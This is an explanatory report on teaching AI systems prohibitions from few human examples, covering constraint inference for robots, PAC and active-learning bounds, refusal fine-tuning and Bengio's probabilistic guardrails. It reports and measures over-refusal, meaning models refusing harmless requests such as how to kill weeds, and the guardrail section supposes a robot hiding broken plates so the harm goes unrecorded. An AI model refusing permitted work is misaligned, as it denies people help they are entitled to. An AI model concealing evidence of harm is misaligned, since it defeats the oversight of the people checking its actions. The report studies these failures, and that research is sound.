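# Teaching AI systems what they must not do from few human examples

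## What it means to learn a prohibition from a few examples

An AI system often has to stay within certain limits whatever its task. A household robot should not smash the crockery, and a chatbot should not explain how to poison a neighbour. Engineers can try to write such a limit down as a rule. They can also collect examples from people, either recordings of acceptable behaviour or judgements about particular cases, and have a learning algorithm find a rule that fits them. Every example takes somebody's time, so it matters how few are enough and what a small set leaves undecided.

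Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, use the example of a kitchen robot that must not break plates, whether it is making a sandwich or clearing the table. This rule is much harder to put into mathematics than a simple limit such as a maximum torque for each joint, and it is easy to forget to specify because a human helper would already know it. Other limits vary from person to person. Feldman, Vincent and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction*, point out that people tolerate different speeds from a quadcopter flying near them.

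### Constraints and the two ways to get them wrong

A constraint is a condition that an agent's behaviour must satisfy whatever task it is pursuing. Robotics researchers usually express it as a cost. In the notation that Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, adopt, each action $a$ in a state $s$ carries a cost $c(s,a)$, and the agent may pursue its task only in ways that keep the expected total within a budget $\epsilon$:

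$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^t c(s_t, a_t)\right] \leq \epsilon$$

The factor $\gamma$ makes later costs count for less. For the kitchen robot, let the cost be 1 when a plate breaks and 0 otherwise. With $\epsilon = 0$ the constraint is hard, and the robot may never break a plate. With $\epsilon = 0.01$ the constraint is soft, and the robot may break, ignoring $\gamma$, one plate per hundred runs on average.

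The unsafe set is everything that the true constraint forbids. For the robot, it includes letting go of a plate above a tiled floor, swinging an arm through the drying rack, and many other actions that nobody has listed. The learner has only an estimate of this set, which can be wrong in two ways. A missed violation is an unacceptable case that the learned constraint permits. For example, a robot that has learned not to drop plates may still plunge a hot one into cold water. A false alarm is an acceptable case that the learned constraint forbids, as when a robot avoids breaking plates by refusing to touch them and so never clears the table.

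A coverage gap is a kind of case for which the examples do not determine the right answer. Suppose every example shows a ceramic plate. A rule that protects all plates and a rule that protects only breakable ones would both fit the examples. When the robot encounters a plastic plate, the learner has to guess which rule is right. It may guess correctly, so a gap is not necessarily an error, but a hundred more examples with ceramic plates would not help. Kim and colleagues note that it is unclear how to choose between two constraints that differ only in states the demonstrator never visits.

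The same parts exist in a chat model that must refuse some requests. The conversation so far corresponds to the robot's state, and the reply to its action. The unsafe set contains the harmful replies, such as working instructions for burgling a house. Giving those instructions is a missed violation, while refusing to answer "How do I kill weeds?" is a false alarm, usually called over-refusal in language models.

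A refusal rate alone cannot show whether a model has learned the right boundary, because a model that refuses many harmless requests may still comply with toxic ones. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) measured both errors in 21 models whose parameters anyone can download. It reported each model's over-refusal rate, the share of harmless requests it refused, and its harmful compliance rate, the share of toxic requests to which it gave an unsafe answer. The two rates were almost uncorrelated across the models (r = −0.032), although a sample of 21 is too small to rule out a moderate correlation in either direction. On the benchmark OR-Bench, Airavata-7B refused 40.70% of harmless requests and still complied harmfully with 11.70% of toxic ones, while Qwen-2.5-7B kept both rates below 1%. The harmful compliance figures are less reliable than the over-refusal figures,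 because the two language models that judged the replies disagreed much more about harmful compliance than about refusals.

### What people can provide and what it costs them

This report deals with five forms of human input: the safe demonstration, the stop label, the correction, the labelled request and the written refusal. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, offer a way to compare what such inputs reveal. They treat each one as a choice from a set of options $C$, and they assume that people usually choose well:

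$$P(c^* \mid r, C) = \frac{e^{\beta r(c^*)}}{\sum_{c \in C} e^{\beta r(c)}}$$

Here $r(c)$ is how much the person values the robot behaviour that option $c$ stands for, and $\beta$ measures how reliably the person picks the best option. The learner infers these values from the person's choice. The inference depends on which options the person passed over, and the learner usually has to assume what those were.

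In a safe demonstration, a person carries out the task acceptably while the robot records it. The person passes over every other path they could have taken, so one recording can rule out a lot. Jeon and colleagues give the example of a robot crossing a room with a rug in it. When a person compares two paths that both reach the goal, the learner can conclude only that walking on the rug is bad. From a demonstration, it can also conclude that reaching the goal is good and that dirtying the rug is bad. However, demonstrations require somebody who can steer the robot well.

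To give a stop label, a person watches a run and halts it the moment it becomes unsafe, which gives the learner one definite point in the unsafe set. If the person halts runs early to be safe, the learned set will include that margin. Feldman and colleagues argue that halting a robot is simpler than steering it. That seems right, but the person also has to watch the runs in which nothing goes wrong. If a robot fails in one run out of twenty, collecting 25 stop labels means watching about 500 runs.

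A person corrects a robot by pushing its arm or changing a few of its steps. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) defines a correction as a change that makes a stretch of behaviour better than it was. It is hard to learn prohibitions from corrections, because behaviour can be worse than the alternative without being forbidden. *Q-OIL* (2026) analysed real interventions and found that people step in when a robot's progress stalls, and that their corrections are often suboptimal. A person may push the arm to protect a plate, or only because the robot is hesitating.

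A labelled request shows only whether the request is acceptable, without giving the reason or a better reply. A written refusal also demonstrates how to reply. In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) paired the instruction "Write a step-by-step guide to breaking into a house" with a refusal that mentions the law and offers help with something legal. Writing such replies is slow, and the researchers had GPT-3.5-turbo draft them, then reviewed the drafts by hand. Even "human examples" can therefore contain rather little human writing.

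Few studies have directly measured how demanding teaching is for people. Koppol, Admoni and Simmons (2021), in *Interaction Considerations in Learning from Humans*, had 144 people try four kinds of input. Half the participants worked on a lunar-landing game and half on image captions. Demonstrations and thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings were among the easiest to give. Marking the best part of a run (or the part of an image that justified a caption) took longest and frustrated people most. Demonstrating may be harder on real robots, because the game had only four controls. Koppol and colleagues did not test stop labels. They class the off switch with the marking tasks that people disliked, but pressing one button is surely less work than setting a double-ended slider.

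The input that is easiest for a person to give is rarely the most informative, so a system choosing what to request has to weigh both. *INQUIRE* (Fitzgerald, Koppol and colleagues, 2022) presents an algorithm that chooses which kind of input to request next. The study used simulated teachers and assumed a cost of 20 for a demonstration, 15 for a correction, 10 for a choice between two runs and 5 for a yes-or-no label. When the algorithm took these costs into account, it generally asked for more yes-or-no labels. The study also found that further demonstrations from the same starting state add little because they are nearly identical. For example, ten recordings of a person lifting the same plate off the same shelf would be little more informative than one.

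### Why demonstrations rarely contain violations

Demonstrators already respect the constraint that the learner has to find, and Liu and colleagues build this into their definition of the learning problem. Recording violations would also be impractical, because it would mean causing damage on purpose, such as breaking plates, and nobody would consider doing that with surgical robots or cars. The learner therefore has to infer what is forbidden from examples of what is allowed.

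A learner can infer a prohibition by looking for shortcuts that the expert did not take. Liu and colleagues describe the procedure on a grid. The learner plans the shortest route to the goal, compares it with the expert's, and marks as forbidden the part of its own route that the expert avoided. It then plans again under that restriction, repeating the process until its route matches the expert's. *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (Chou, Berenson and Ozay, 2018) uses the same idea, treating any path as unsafe if it scores better on the expert's objective than the demonstrated one. The inference works only if the learner knows what the expert was trying to achieve, because otherwise it cannot tell that the expert took a detour.

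This approach has two weaknesses. First, the expert may have taken the detour for a harmless reason, or for no reason at all. Kim and colleagues report that earlier methods often forbade everything the expert did not do, which produces false alarms. Second, some dangerous behaviour offers no shortcut. For example, an expert making toast would not juggle plates, but juggling would not make the toast any sooner, so its absence from the recordings is little evidence that it is forbidden. A method that forbids only tempting shortcuts would therefore fail to forbid juggling.

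### Refusal training and over-refusal

Written refusals tend to have the opposite imbalance. People write them in response to harmful requests, so most of the examples fall on the forbidden side of the boundary and few show the harmless requests just across it.

Developers first train a language model on a very large body of text (pretraining), then train it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples (fine-tuning), typically requests paired with good replies. In refusal training, the set includes harmful requests paired with replies that decline them. These pairs don't guarantee that the model will learn to respond to the harm in a request. If the word "kill" appears in the training requests only when somebody wants to hurt a person, then refusing every request that contains "kill" fits the examples just as well. A model that learns this rule will also refuse a gardener who asks how to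 kill weeds.

The standard way to test whether a model has learned a prohibition too broadly is to ask it harmless questions that look harmful. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) has 250 of these, written by hand, with 25 for each of ten types. One type uses a violent verb with a harmless target, such as killing weeds or gutting a fish. Others use figures of speech ("kill time"), fictional settings (stealing a car in a video game) or plain requests for a definition ("What is armed robbery?"). A model that answers everything would pass all of these, so the suite also has 200 unsafe questions. The researchers made them by changing the safe ones as little as possible, so that a question about killing a Python process becomes one about killing a person. They sorted the replies into full compliance, full refusal and partial refusal, where the model objects and then answers anyway.

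The first results are now mainly of historical interest, but they show what the test detects. With the standing safety instructions Meta originally supplied, Llama 2 fully refused 38% of the safe questions and partially refused another 21.6%. For example, it would not say how to kill someone in the game Call of Duty. A Mistral model without safety instructions answered almost every safe question but fully refused only 23.5% of the unsafe ones. Röttger and colleagues suspected that unbalanced training data had led the models to rely too heavily on particular words, but they could not check because neither company had published its data.

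A bad result on XSTest exposes a specific weakness, but a good result proves much less, as Röttger and colleagues stress, because the questions are short, in English, and never part of a longer conversation. The problem did not end with the models of 2023. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) still uses the Python process to illustrate it, and notes that training a model to reject more toxic requests can also make it reject more requests that only look toxic.

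### Two meanings of "few"

Researchers use "few" for two quite different situations. In the first, the examples are nearly all the learner has. Feldman and colleagues work with about 25 unsafe samples, where comparable methods need hundreds. Their system flags a new state if it lies close enough to one that a person has already marked, so its knowledge of the unsafe set comes from those samples and from the engineer's choice of what counts as close. (Theory can still attach a guarantee to such a small sample, under assumptions that the next section sets out.)

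In the second situation, the few examples are added to a much larger body of training. Bianchi and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained model on 20,000 general examples plus between 100 and 2,000 safety examples, and reported that a few hundred safety examples made a substantial difference. One of their side experiments suggests why so few could matter. A model fine-tuned without safety examples gave a safe answer when asked for its opinion of a hateful claim, but often complied when told to write an argument for the same kind of claim. The model apparently had some representation of what is objectionable but did not apply it to instructions. (Some of that representation may have come from the 20,000 general examples, which another company's model had helped to generate.) If this reading is right, the safety examples mostly taught the model when to use a distinction it could already draw.

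The example counts are therefore not directly comparable. Twenty-five stop labels for a quadcopter and 300 refusals for a language model are both "few", but the second number leaves out all the text used in pretraining. The refusal experiments don't show that 300 examples are enough to teach a prohibition from scratch, and the robot experiments don't show that 25 would be enough for a chatbot.

Evidence on how few examples suffice comes from several kinds of study that address different questions. In active querying (last row), the learner or an algorithm chooses which cases people label next.

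| Kind of study | Question it can answer |
|---|---|
| Learning theory | Under stated assumptions, how many examples keep the error rate below a chosen level? |
| Robot experiments with safe demonstrations | Can a learner recover a known constraint from behaviour that never violates it? |
| Robot experiments with labels of unsafe behaviour | How much safer does a particular robot become after a handful of labels? |
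| Fine-tuning experiments | How do refusals of harmful and harmless requests change as refusal examples increase? |
| Held-out tests and incident reports | On which kinds of unfamiliar case does a trained system get the boundary wrong? |
| Studies of human labellers | How far do people agree on what is unacceptable? |
| Trials of active querying | Does choosing the cases well reduce the number of labels needed? |

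## What theory says a small sample can guarantee

In 1984 the computer scientist Leslie Valiant introduced a framework for working out how many examples a learner needs to find a rule that is "probably approximately correct" (PAC). This means that, with high confidence, the rule errs on only a small share of new cases.

The simplest PAC result concerns a finite list $H$ of candidate rules, each of which divides all cases into acceptable and unacceptable. One candidate is the true constraint. Cases arrive independently at random from a fixed source, a person labels $n$ of them correctly, and the learner returns any candidate that agrees with every label. The engineer chooses an acceptable error rate $\epsilon$ and an acceptable chance $\delta$ that the sample misleads the learner. (This $\epsilon$ is a share of wrong answers, not the cost budget of the previous section.)

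### How many labels eliminate the bad rules

Karlin (2017), in *Algorithms and Uncertainty*, gives a short proof. Take one bad rule, meaning one that is wrong on at least a share $\epsilon$ of cases. It agrees with a single random label with probability at most $1-\epsilon$, and with all $n$ labels with probability at most $(1-\epsilon)^n$, which is no more than $e^{-\epsilon n}$. The list contains at most $|H|$ bad rules, so the chance that any of them survives is at most $|H|e^{-\epsilon n}$. Requiring this to be no more than $\delta$ and solving for $n$ gives

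$$n \geq \frac{\ln|H| + \ln(1/\delta)}{\epsilon}$$

With 1,000 candidate rules, a 1% error rate and 95% confidence, the calculation is (6.91 + 3.00)/0.01, or about 991 labels. Enlarging the list is cheap because its size enters only through a logarithm. Reducing the error rate is expensive:

| Candidate rules | Labels for 1% error | Labels for 0.1% error |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 1,682 | 16,812 |
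| 1,000 | 991 | 9,904 |
| 10 | 530 | 5,299 |
| 1 | 300 | 2,996 |

These figures hold only if some candidate rule fits every label. If none does, because the true rule is missing from the list or the labels are noisy, the learner has to estimate error rates instead of eliminating rules. Karlin's bound for that case has $\epsilon^2$ in the denominator, so estimating the error of all 1,000 candidates to within one percentage point takes about 53,000 labels.

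### What pretrained features save

Under the same bound, pretraining can reduce the number of labels needed by making a rule shorter to describe. Fewer than $2^b$ rules have a description shorter than $b$ bits, so $\ln|H|$ is at most $b \ln 2$, and each extra bit adds about 69 labels at 1% error. If a rule about plates took 10,000 bits to write in terms of raw camera pixels, learning it would take roughly 693,000 labels. If a pretrained network already computes features such as "breakable" and "height above the floor", the rule might need only 10 bits, and about 993 labels would be enough.

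This may partly explain why a few hundred written refusals can change a pretrained language model so much. The explanation is rough because it is hard to count the rules that fine-tuning could realistically produce in a large network. The saving in examples also depends on the network's features preserving the distinction that matters. If those features are identical for ceramic and plastic plates, no rule built on them can treat the plates differently.

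Good features shrink $\ln|H|$ but don't change the other term, $\ln(1/\delta)/\epsilon$, so the bound still requires at least about 300 labels at 1% error and 95% confidence. Suppose only two candidate rules remain, one that protects all plates and one that protects only breakable ones, and 1% of cases involve a plastic plate. Only a label on a plastic plate can separate the two rules, and it takes 299 random labels to have a 95% chance of getting one. A learner might favour the right rule from the start and need no labels, but then nothing in the data would show that the rule was right.

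Twenty-five random labels are far below this floor. Even if the engineer fixes a single rule in advance and it agrees with all 25, the bound guarantees only that its error is below about 12%. (The quadcopter system in the previous section gets a guarantee from about 25 unsafe samples by another method, conformal prediction, which a later section explains.)

### Rare dangers that random labels miss

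A guarantee of a low error rate is weak when forbidden cases are rare, because a rule can meet it and still miss every violation. If 0.1% of all cases are forbidden, a rule that permits everything is wrong only 0.1% of the time, well within a 1% target.

Random sampling may also fail to produce even one example of the danger. If a forbidden region has probability $p$, the chance that $n$ random labels all fall outside it is

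$$(1-p)^n$$

A random sample of $n = 500$ labeled examples has about a 61% chance of missing a region with probability $p = 0.001$. Getting that chance below 5% takes about 3,000 labels. If there are ten separate regions of this size, 500 labels will miss six of them on average. A deployed chatbot that receives a million requests would still see about 1,000 from each region.

Engineers therefore rarely rely on random sampling. They deliberately collect harmful requests, so the hazards they can name are far more common in the training set than in ordinary use. This does not help with hazards that nobody has thought of. It also means that the guarantee of a 1% error rate now applies to the mixture of requests the engineers assembled, not to the requests users will send.

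The learner's default for unlabelled cases determines which kind of error it makes. Karlin analyses a case where the true positive set is a rectangle and the learner draws the smallest rectangle around the positive examples. For example, a quadcopter flight might be acceptable if its speed and height both lie within certain ranges. A learner that permits only flights inside the smallest rectangle around the labelled acceptable ones will never permit an unacceptable flight, so all its errors are false alarms. About 1,750 labels keep false alarms below 1% of cases with 95% confidence. If the unacceptable flights formed the rectangle instead, and the learner forbade only flights inside the smallest rectangle around the labelled unacceptable ones, all its errors would be missed violations.

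The first learner is safe only if its assumption about the shape is right. If the acceptable range has a forbidden pocket in the middle, such as a speed at which the frame starts to shake, the rectangle will include it.

### When choosing the cases helps

*Coarse sample complexity bounds for active learning* (Dasgupta, 2005) studies learners that choose which cases from an unlabelled pool to have labelled. It shows that the benefit of choosing can range from enormous to almost nothing, even within one simple family of rules.

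The most favourable case is a single threshold. For example, a quadcopter's speed might be acceptable below some limit and unacceptable above it. The learner asks a person about the middle of the range of possible speeds. If the person accepts that speed, the limit must be higher, and if not, it must be lower. Either answer halves the range. Ten questions divide it by 1,024, so the limit is known to within 1/1000 of the cases. Reaching the same precision with randomly chosen examples would take thousands of labels.

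Now suppose that the unacceptable speeds form a small interval with acceptable speeds on both sides. If we divide the line into $1/\epsilon$ intervals of equal probability, any one of them might be the forbidden one. An answer of "acceptable" rules out only the interval that contains the speed in question. No strategy can halve the possibilities with each question, so the learner needs on the order of $1/\epsilon$ labels. With 1,000 intervals, 500 well-chosen questions have a 50% chance of finding the forbidden interval. Questions about 500 random speeds have a 39% chance, so careful choice adds rather little.

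A learner needs far fewer questions once it has found one example on each side of the boundary. Dasgupta describes a procedure that asks about random cases until it has both an acceptable and an unacceptable one, then uses binary search to find the edges. If the forbidden interval covers 10% of cases, about 22 random questions give a 90% chance of hitting it, and another 20 or so locate both edges to within 1/1000. If it covers 0.1%, the first stage alone takes about 2,300 questions, so querying is much better at refining a known boundary than at discovering unknown dangers.

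One exception is when the same rule governs two groups of cases and forbids a tiny part of the common group but half of the rare group. The learner can then locate the rule by asking about cases in the rare group, and use it to work out where to look in the common one. In Dasgupta's example, this reduces the number of labels to the order of $\log(1/\epsilon)$, but the learner may have to collect an enormous number of unlabelled cases before the rare group appears. It also has to know in advance that the same rule applies to both groups.

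Balcan, Hanneke and Wortman (2008) object that lower bounds of order $1/\epsilon$ "should be interpreted carefully", because active learning does help in the limit, often exponentially. The interval example shows how both results can hold. Finding a forbidden interval of fixed width takes a number of labels that doesn't depend on the target error, and after that each further gain in precision takes few labels. The initial search therefore matters less as the target error shrinks towards zero. But somebody with only 500 labels is not working in the limit, and the search alone may require more labels than they have.

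### Learners that can decline to answer

A learner with a small sample can also decline to answer when the examples do not settle a case. *Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) defines a learner that must either answer accurately or return "I don't know", after which it receives the correct label. It may return "I don't know" only a limited number of times, even if an adversary chooses the order of the cases.

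Given a finite list of rules and correct labels, their algorithm keeps every rule that is consistent with the labels so far. If all the remaining rules agree on a new case, it gives their shared answer. If they disagree, it returns "I don't know" and receives the correct label, which eliminates at least one rule. The algorithm can therefore decline at most $|H| - 1$ times. With 1,000 candidates the limit is 999, close to the 991 random labels calculated above, but this learner makes no mistakes. Avoiding mistakes can require far more labels when the list is longer. With a million candidates, the algorithm could decline 999,999 times, whereas the PAC bound needs 1,682 random labels to get the error below 1%.

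A small set of possible rules can limit how often a learner is unsure. Li and colleagues imagine a bar where a fight breaks out whenever a certain patron is present, unless a certain peacemaker is there too. With ten patrons there are 1,024 possible groups but only 90 possible pairs of troublemaker and peacemaker. An owner who reasons about pairs will be unsure of the outcome at most 89 times.

Other families of rules are much harder. Suppose an action is permitted only if it meets every condition on an unknown checklist, drawn from 40 possible conditions. A learner that is not allowed to make any mistakes might have to answer "I don't know" about a million times, since the worst case grows as $2^{n/2}$ for $n$ conditions. A learner that forbids whatever it is unsure about makes at most 41 mistakes, all of them false alarms. Forbidding when unsure can therefore take far less human feedback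 than asking each time, provided that someone tells the learner when it has forbidden something harmless.

These guarantees fail if the true rule is not on the list, because agreement between the surviving rules is evidence of safety only if one of them is right. Suppose every candidate rule concerns dropping plates and none concerns sudden changes of temperature. All of them will allow the robot to plunge a hot plate into cold water, so the learner will permit it without asking. Li and colleagues leave the case where the true rule is missing as an open problem.

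Asking for help is harder when a single error can be irreparable. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) gives the example of two untried actions, one leading to permanently high reward and the other to permanently low reward. No learner can tell them apart without more information. Some theorists avoid the problem by assuming that every error is recoverable, and others by giving the learner enough prior knowledge to stay safe. The third option is to provide a mentor the learner can ask.

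Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, prove that, in general, a learner with a mentor is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe, meaning any irreparable harm, unless it keeps asking the mentor for help at a constant rate. Their proof divides the possible inputs into many sections, each with its own safe action, so help in one section does not show the learner what is safe in another. A learner that asks too rarely has to guess in most sections. Each wrong guess carries only a small risk, but over a long enough run these risks add up to a near certainty of catastrophe.

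They also give an algorithm that works under stronger assumptions. The mentor's policy must belong to a known family that is simple enough to learn when there are no catastrophes, and the mentor's advice for one input must remain nearly as good for similar inputs. The algorithm mostly follows what it has learned, but asks for help when an input is far from every relevant input the mentor has handled. As the run lengthens, both the extra risk of catastrophe and the share of steps on which it asks for help fall towards zero. The 2025 paper extends the approach to agents that must also earn high reward.

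The rate of queries can fall towards zero while the total remains large. In the 2024 result, the number of queries over $T$ steps grows roughly as $T^{(4n+1)/(4n+2)}$, where $n$ is the number of dimensions needed to describe an input. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, a million steps means about 100,000 queries with one dimension and about 720,000 with ten. This is an upper bound for one algorithm, and real systems may need fewer, but the result does not show that a handful of queries is enough.

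### Judging actions by the worst plausible theory

A learner can also weigh its remaining hypotheses by how plausible they are. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) use this idea in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* to design a guardrail, a separate check that blocks an agent's action if the risk of harm is too high. They assume that one of the hypotheses is correct, but the learner doesn't know which. A majority vote among the hypotheses could overrule the correct one. Using the highest risk that any hypothesis predicts cannot underestimate the true risk, but one absurdly pessimistic hypothesis could block every action. The guardrail therefore considers only the hypotheses that remain plausible given the data.

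Each theory $i$ starts with a prior probability $P(i)$, and the data $Z_{1:t}$ up to time $t$ raise or lower its weight. The guardrail ranks the theories by their current weight. It keeps a theory if its weight is at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the combined weight of that theory and all those ranked above it. Let $I^\alpha$ be the set it keeps, $i^*$ the true theory and $H_t = 1$ the event that harm occurs. If $\alpha < \delta P(i^*)$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$, the following holds at every time $t$ and in every context $x_t$:

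$$P(H_t = 1 \mid Z_{1:t}, i^*, x_t) \leq \max_{i \in I^\alpha} P(H_t = 1 \mid Z_{1:t}, i, x_t)$$

The true risk is then no greater than the highest risk that any of the remaining theories predicts. The result does not require the data to be independent or to come from an unchanging source. It also holds from the first observation, so a small sample does not invalidate it. With few data, however, many theories survive, and the most alarming of them may forbid nearly everything. Further examples mainly make the guardrail less restrictive. (A second version of the bound, for independent data, holds only after enough observations, and the theorem does not give the number.)

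Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrails in a simulated game with ten possible actions. An agent tried to earn rewards over at most 25 steps, and the game exploded if a reward exceeded a threshold. There were 1,024 equally likely theories about how rewards depended on actions, so a 95% guarantee requires $\alpha$ below about 0.00005, and a guardrail with $\alpha$ that low has to consider all 1,024 at the start. Over 10,000 games, guardrails with $\alpha$ near zero rejected almost all actions, so there were few explosions and little reward. Guardrails with $\alpha$ close to 1 rarely intervened, and explosions were frequent.

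Even a guardrail given the true theory often failed when it allowed actions with up to a 10% risk. Twenty-five actions at that risk would cause an explosion in about 93% of games. The risk limit for each action therefore has to be much lower than the risk people would accept over a whole run.

The bound holds only if the true theory has a non-zero prior probability. If its prior is zero, no amount of data can raise its weight, and every theory the guardrail still considers may predict little harm. Engineers can reduce this danger by including more theories, but this spreads the prior more thinly. A smaller $P(i^*)$ requires a smaller $\alpha$, so the guardrail considers more theories that predict harm and raises more false alarms. Bengio and colleagues list overcaution among the unsolved problems, noting that some simple theories may wrongly treat harmless actions as harmful, however large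 the dataset.

A more basic objection is that the theories must represent harm correctly. Suppose that harm means a broken plate in one theory and a record of a broken plate in another. As long as the records are accurate, both theories predict exactly the same data, so no number of accurate labels can favour the right one. Their predictions differ when a robot hides the pieces and the break goes unrecorded. Bengio and colleagues reply that a sufficiently small $\alpha$ keeps both theories in the set. If tampering with the records is harmful under the correct theory, the guardrail can then block the first attempt. This still requires somebody to have included the correct notion of harm among the theories.

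Labels alone are unlikely to provide such a notion. In *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*, Bengio calls it impractical for people to label many situations that match the desired constraint. He suggests that a system should instead learn to interpret a written safety specification and assign probabilities to its possible meanings.

His group has since developed the guardrail idea into Scientist AI, a proposed system trained to estimate whether statements are true rather than to please users or pursue goals. In an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, a user asks whether certain steps would produce a deadly toxin. The system estimates how much releasing its answer would increase the risk of harm, and withholds the answer if the increase is too large. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*,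 argue that training is unlikely to produce a predictor that systematically hides danger. Their argument does not cover honest mistakes caused by a lack of data. They also leave open whether a finite dataset contains enough information to recognise the relevant hazards, so it is still unknown how few examples are enough for this newest version of the guardrail.

### How far future cases must resemble past ones

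Every guarantee in this section assumes some connection between the labelled cases and later ones. The PAC bound assumes that both come from the same source. Dasgupta's active learner chooses which cases get labelled, but its error rate still refers to cases from the same source as the unlabelled pool. Conformal prediction usually relies on a similar assumption.

When this assumption fails, the guarantee weakens or disappears, depending on how conditions change. If the change makes no kind of case more than $k$ times as common as before, the error rate can rise at most $k$-fold. A rule with 1% error could reach 20% when $k$ is 20. This could happen to a chatbot if users discover a phrasing that it handles badly and share it. If the change introduces a kind of case that the original source never produced, $k$ has no upper limit and the bound gives no protection.

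"Knows what it knows" learning requires the true rule to stay the same and to be on the learner's original list of candidate rules, but the cases need not come from a stable source. Plaut and colleagues instead require advice to carry over between similar cases, and whether it does depends on how the system measures similarity. A question about killing a Python process and one about killing a person are nearly identical in wording, so a system that compares wording would apply the answer for one to the other, which would be wrong.

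The harm bound for changing data still holds if the world changes, as long as the true theory describes that change and has some prior weight. If a new chemical process makes a previously harmless request dangerous, the guarantee covers that request only if the theories included that possibility before the process existed.

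## Robot experiments that infer constraints from safe demonstrations

The bounds in the previous section mostly assume that people label unacceptable cases as well as acceptable ones. A robot that learns from safe demonstrations has only acceptable examples, so it infers the unsafe set from the more efficient routes that skilled demonstrators did not take.

Suppose a robot crosses a floor of square tiles, one tile per move. Tiles A, B and C lie in a row between the start and the goal, so the straight route takes four moves. The demonstrator instead steps up a row, goes across and steps down again, which takes six. If the demonstrator wanted to arrive in as few moves as possible, at least one of the three tiles is forbidden, which leaves seven of the eight possible combinations of allowed and forbidden tiles.

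In another demonstration, somebody crosses the row from top to bottom through A. This shows that A is safe, so B, C or both must be forbidden. When somebody crosses the row through C in a third demonstration, only B can explain the original detour. The learner can now infer that B is forbidden, although nobody labelled it or stepped on it.

### From tiles to an algorithm

Chou and colleagues turned this reasoning into an algorithm for robots with more realistic motion. The algorithm infers only the constraint, so it must be given the objective that each demonstrator was minimising, how the robot moves, the limits on its controls, and where each task starts and ends.

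The algorithm first collects paths that the robot could physically follow and that score better than the demonstrated path on the task's objective. It treats each whole path, with all its positions and control inputs, as a single point in a high-dimensional space. The paths that meet both conditions form a region of that space, which the algorithm explores by "hit-and-run" sampling. It starts at a point inside the region, picks a random direction, moves a random distance without leaving the region, and repeats. As the number of samples grows, they approach an even spread over the region.

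A long path that would have been better than the demonstrated one reveals little about which cells are forbidden, because any of its cells could be the forbidden one. A path with eight undetermined cells rules out only one in 256 of the possible unsafe sets, while a path with one undetermined cell rules out half of them. Chou and colleagues therefore hold most of the demonstrated path fixed and vary a short stretch at a time.

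The next step is an integer program, a search for whole numbers that satisfy a list of conditions. Each cell $z$ gets a value $O(z)$, which is 1 if the cell is forbidden and 0 if it is safe. The conditions are

$$\sum_{z \in \text{demonstration}} O(z) = 0 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \sum_{z \in \text{cheaper path}} O(z) \geq 1$$

for every demonstration and every cheaper path. In the tile example, $O(A)$ and $O(C)$ are 0 and the three values must add up to at least 1, so $O(B)$ is 1. Usually several assignments satisfy all the conditions. To find out whether a particular cell is certainly forbidden, the algorithm declares it safe and runs the search again. If no solution remains, the cell must be forbidden.

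Chou and colleagues illustrated the gain on a 5×5 grid with a U-shaped forbidden region. At the start, $2^{25}$ (about 34 million) unsafe sets were possible. The table shows how many were still possible after each demonstration.

| Demonstrations | Using the demonstrations alone | Adding the cheaper paths |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 262,144 | 11,648 |
| 2 | 4,096 | 48 |
| 3 | 1,024 | 12 |
| 4 | 256 | 3 |

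More demonstrations would not narrow the three possibilities to one. The two cells still in doubt are both in fact forbidden, so no safe demonstration will cross either of them. No task on this grid has a path that is better than the demonstrated one and crosses only one of these cells, so the learner cannot determine whether one or both are forbidden.

### What safe demonstrations cannot reveal

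Chou and colleagues prove that this kind of inference can show a state is forbidden only if the state lies within one time step of the edge of the unsafe set. When a path scores better than the demonstration, the learner can conclude that a particular state on it is forbidden only if it knows that all the others are safe. The forbidden state therefore comes immediately before or after a safe one, so it can be no farther from the edge than the robot can travel in one step. As time steps get shorter, the region that can be proved forbidden shrinks to the edge.

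This matters because the demonstrations reveal only parts of the edge. If the learner knew the whole edge, it could keep the robot out of the interior, since a robot cannot get there without first landing in the outer layer. But when the cost is path length, for example, no shortcut enters a long straight wall at just one point, so the learner cannot tell which cells along the wall are unsafe. Engineers could request demonstrations near such cells or let the robot learn from observed failures, which later sections cover.

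How much one example reveals depends on how the learner describes the world. In another simulation, a vehicle had to avoid slopes steeper than 0.05, and the algorithm recovered this limit exactly from a single path. The researchers had already told it that only steepness mattered, so it just had to find one number on a scale divided into steps of 0.005. As the previous section described, good features reduce the number of examples a learner needs.

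Without such help, a grid quickly becomes too large to use, since ten divisions per dimension give 100 cells for a floor but ten million for a robot arm with seven joints. *Learning Parametric Constraints in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (Chou, Ozay and Berenson, 2019) replaces the grid with a shape, such as a box, whose edges the learner has to find. A seven-dimensional box can be described with only 14 numbers. The learner can then classify a state as guaranteed safe if it is safe under every box that fits the data, guaranteed unsafe if it is unsafe under every such box, and unsure otherwise.

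These guarantees fail if the shape is too simple to represent the unsafe set. A complicated set may need several boxes, and the demonstrations can establish only the minimum number. Chou and colleagues point out that the demonstrations may never reach some part of the constraint, so they cannot prove that enough boxes are in use. An engineer can allow more boxes than seem necessary, but then the learner can classify fewer states as definitely safe or unsafe.

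### Why so many constraints fit

Forbidding every cell that no demonstration visited always satisfies the integer program, even when the demonstrators are perfect. Any path more efficient than a demonstrated one must leave the demonstrated cells somewhere, so this solution explains every detour. It also makes the robot useless for any new task.

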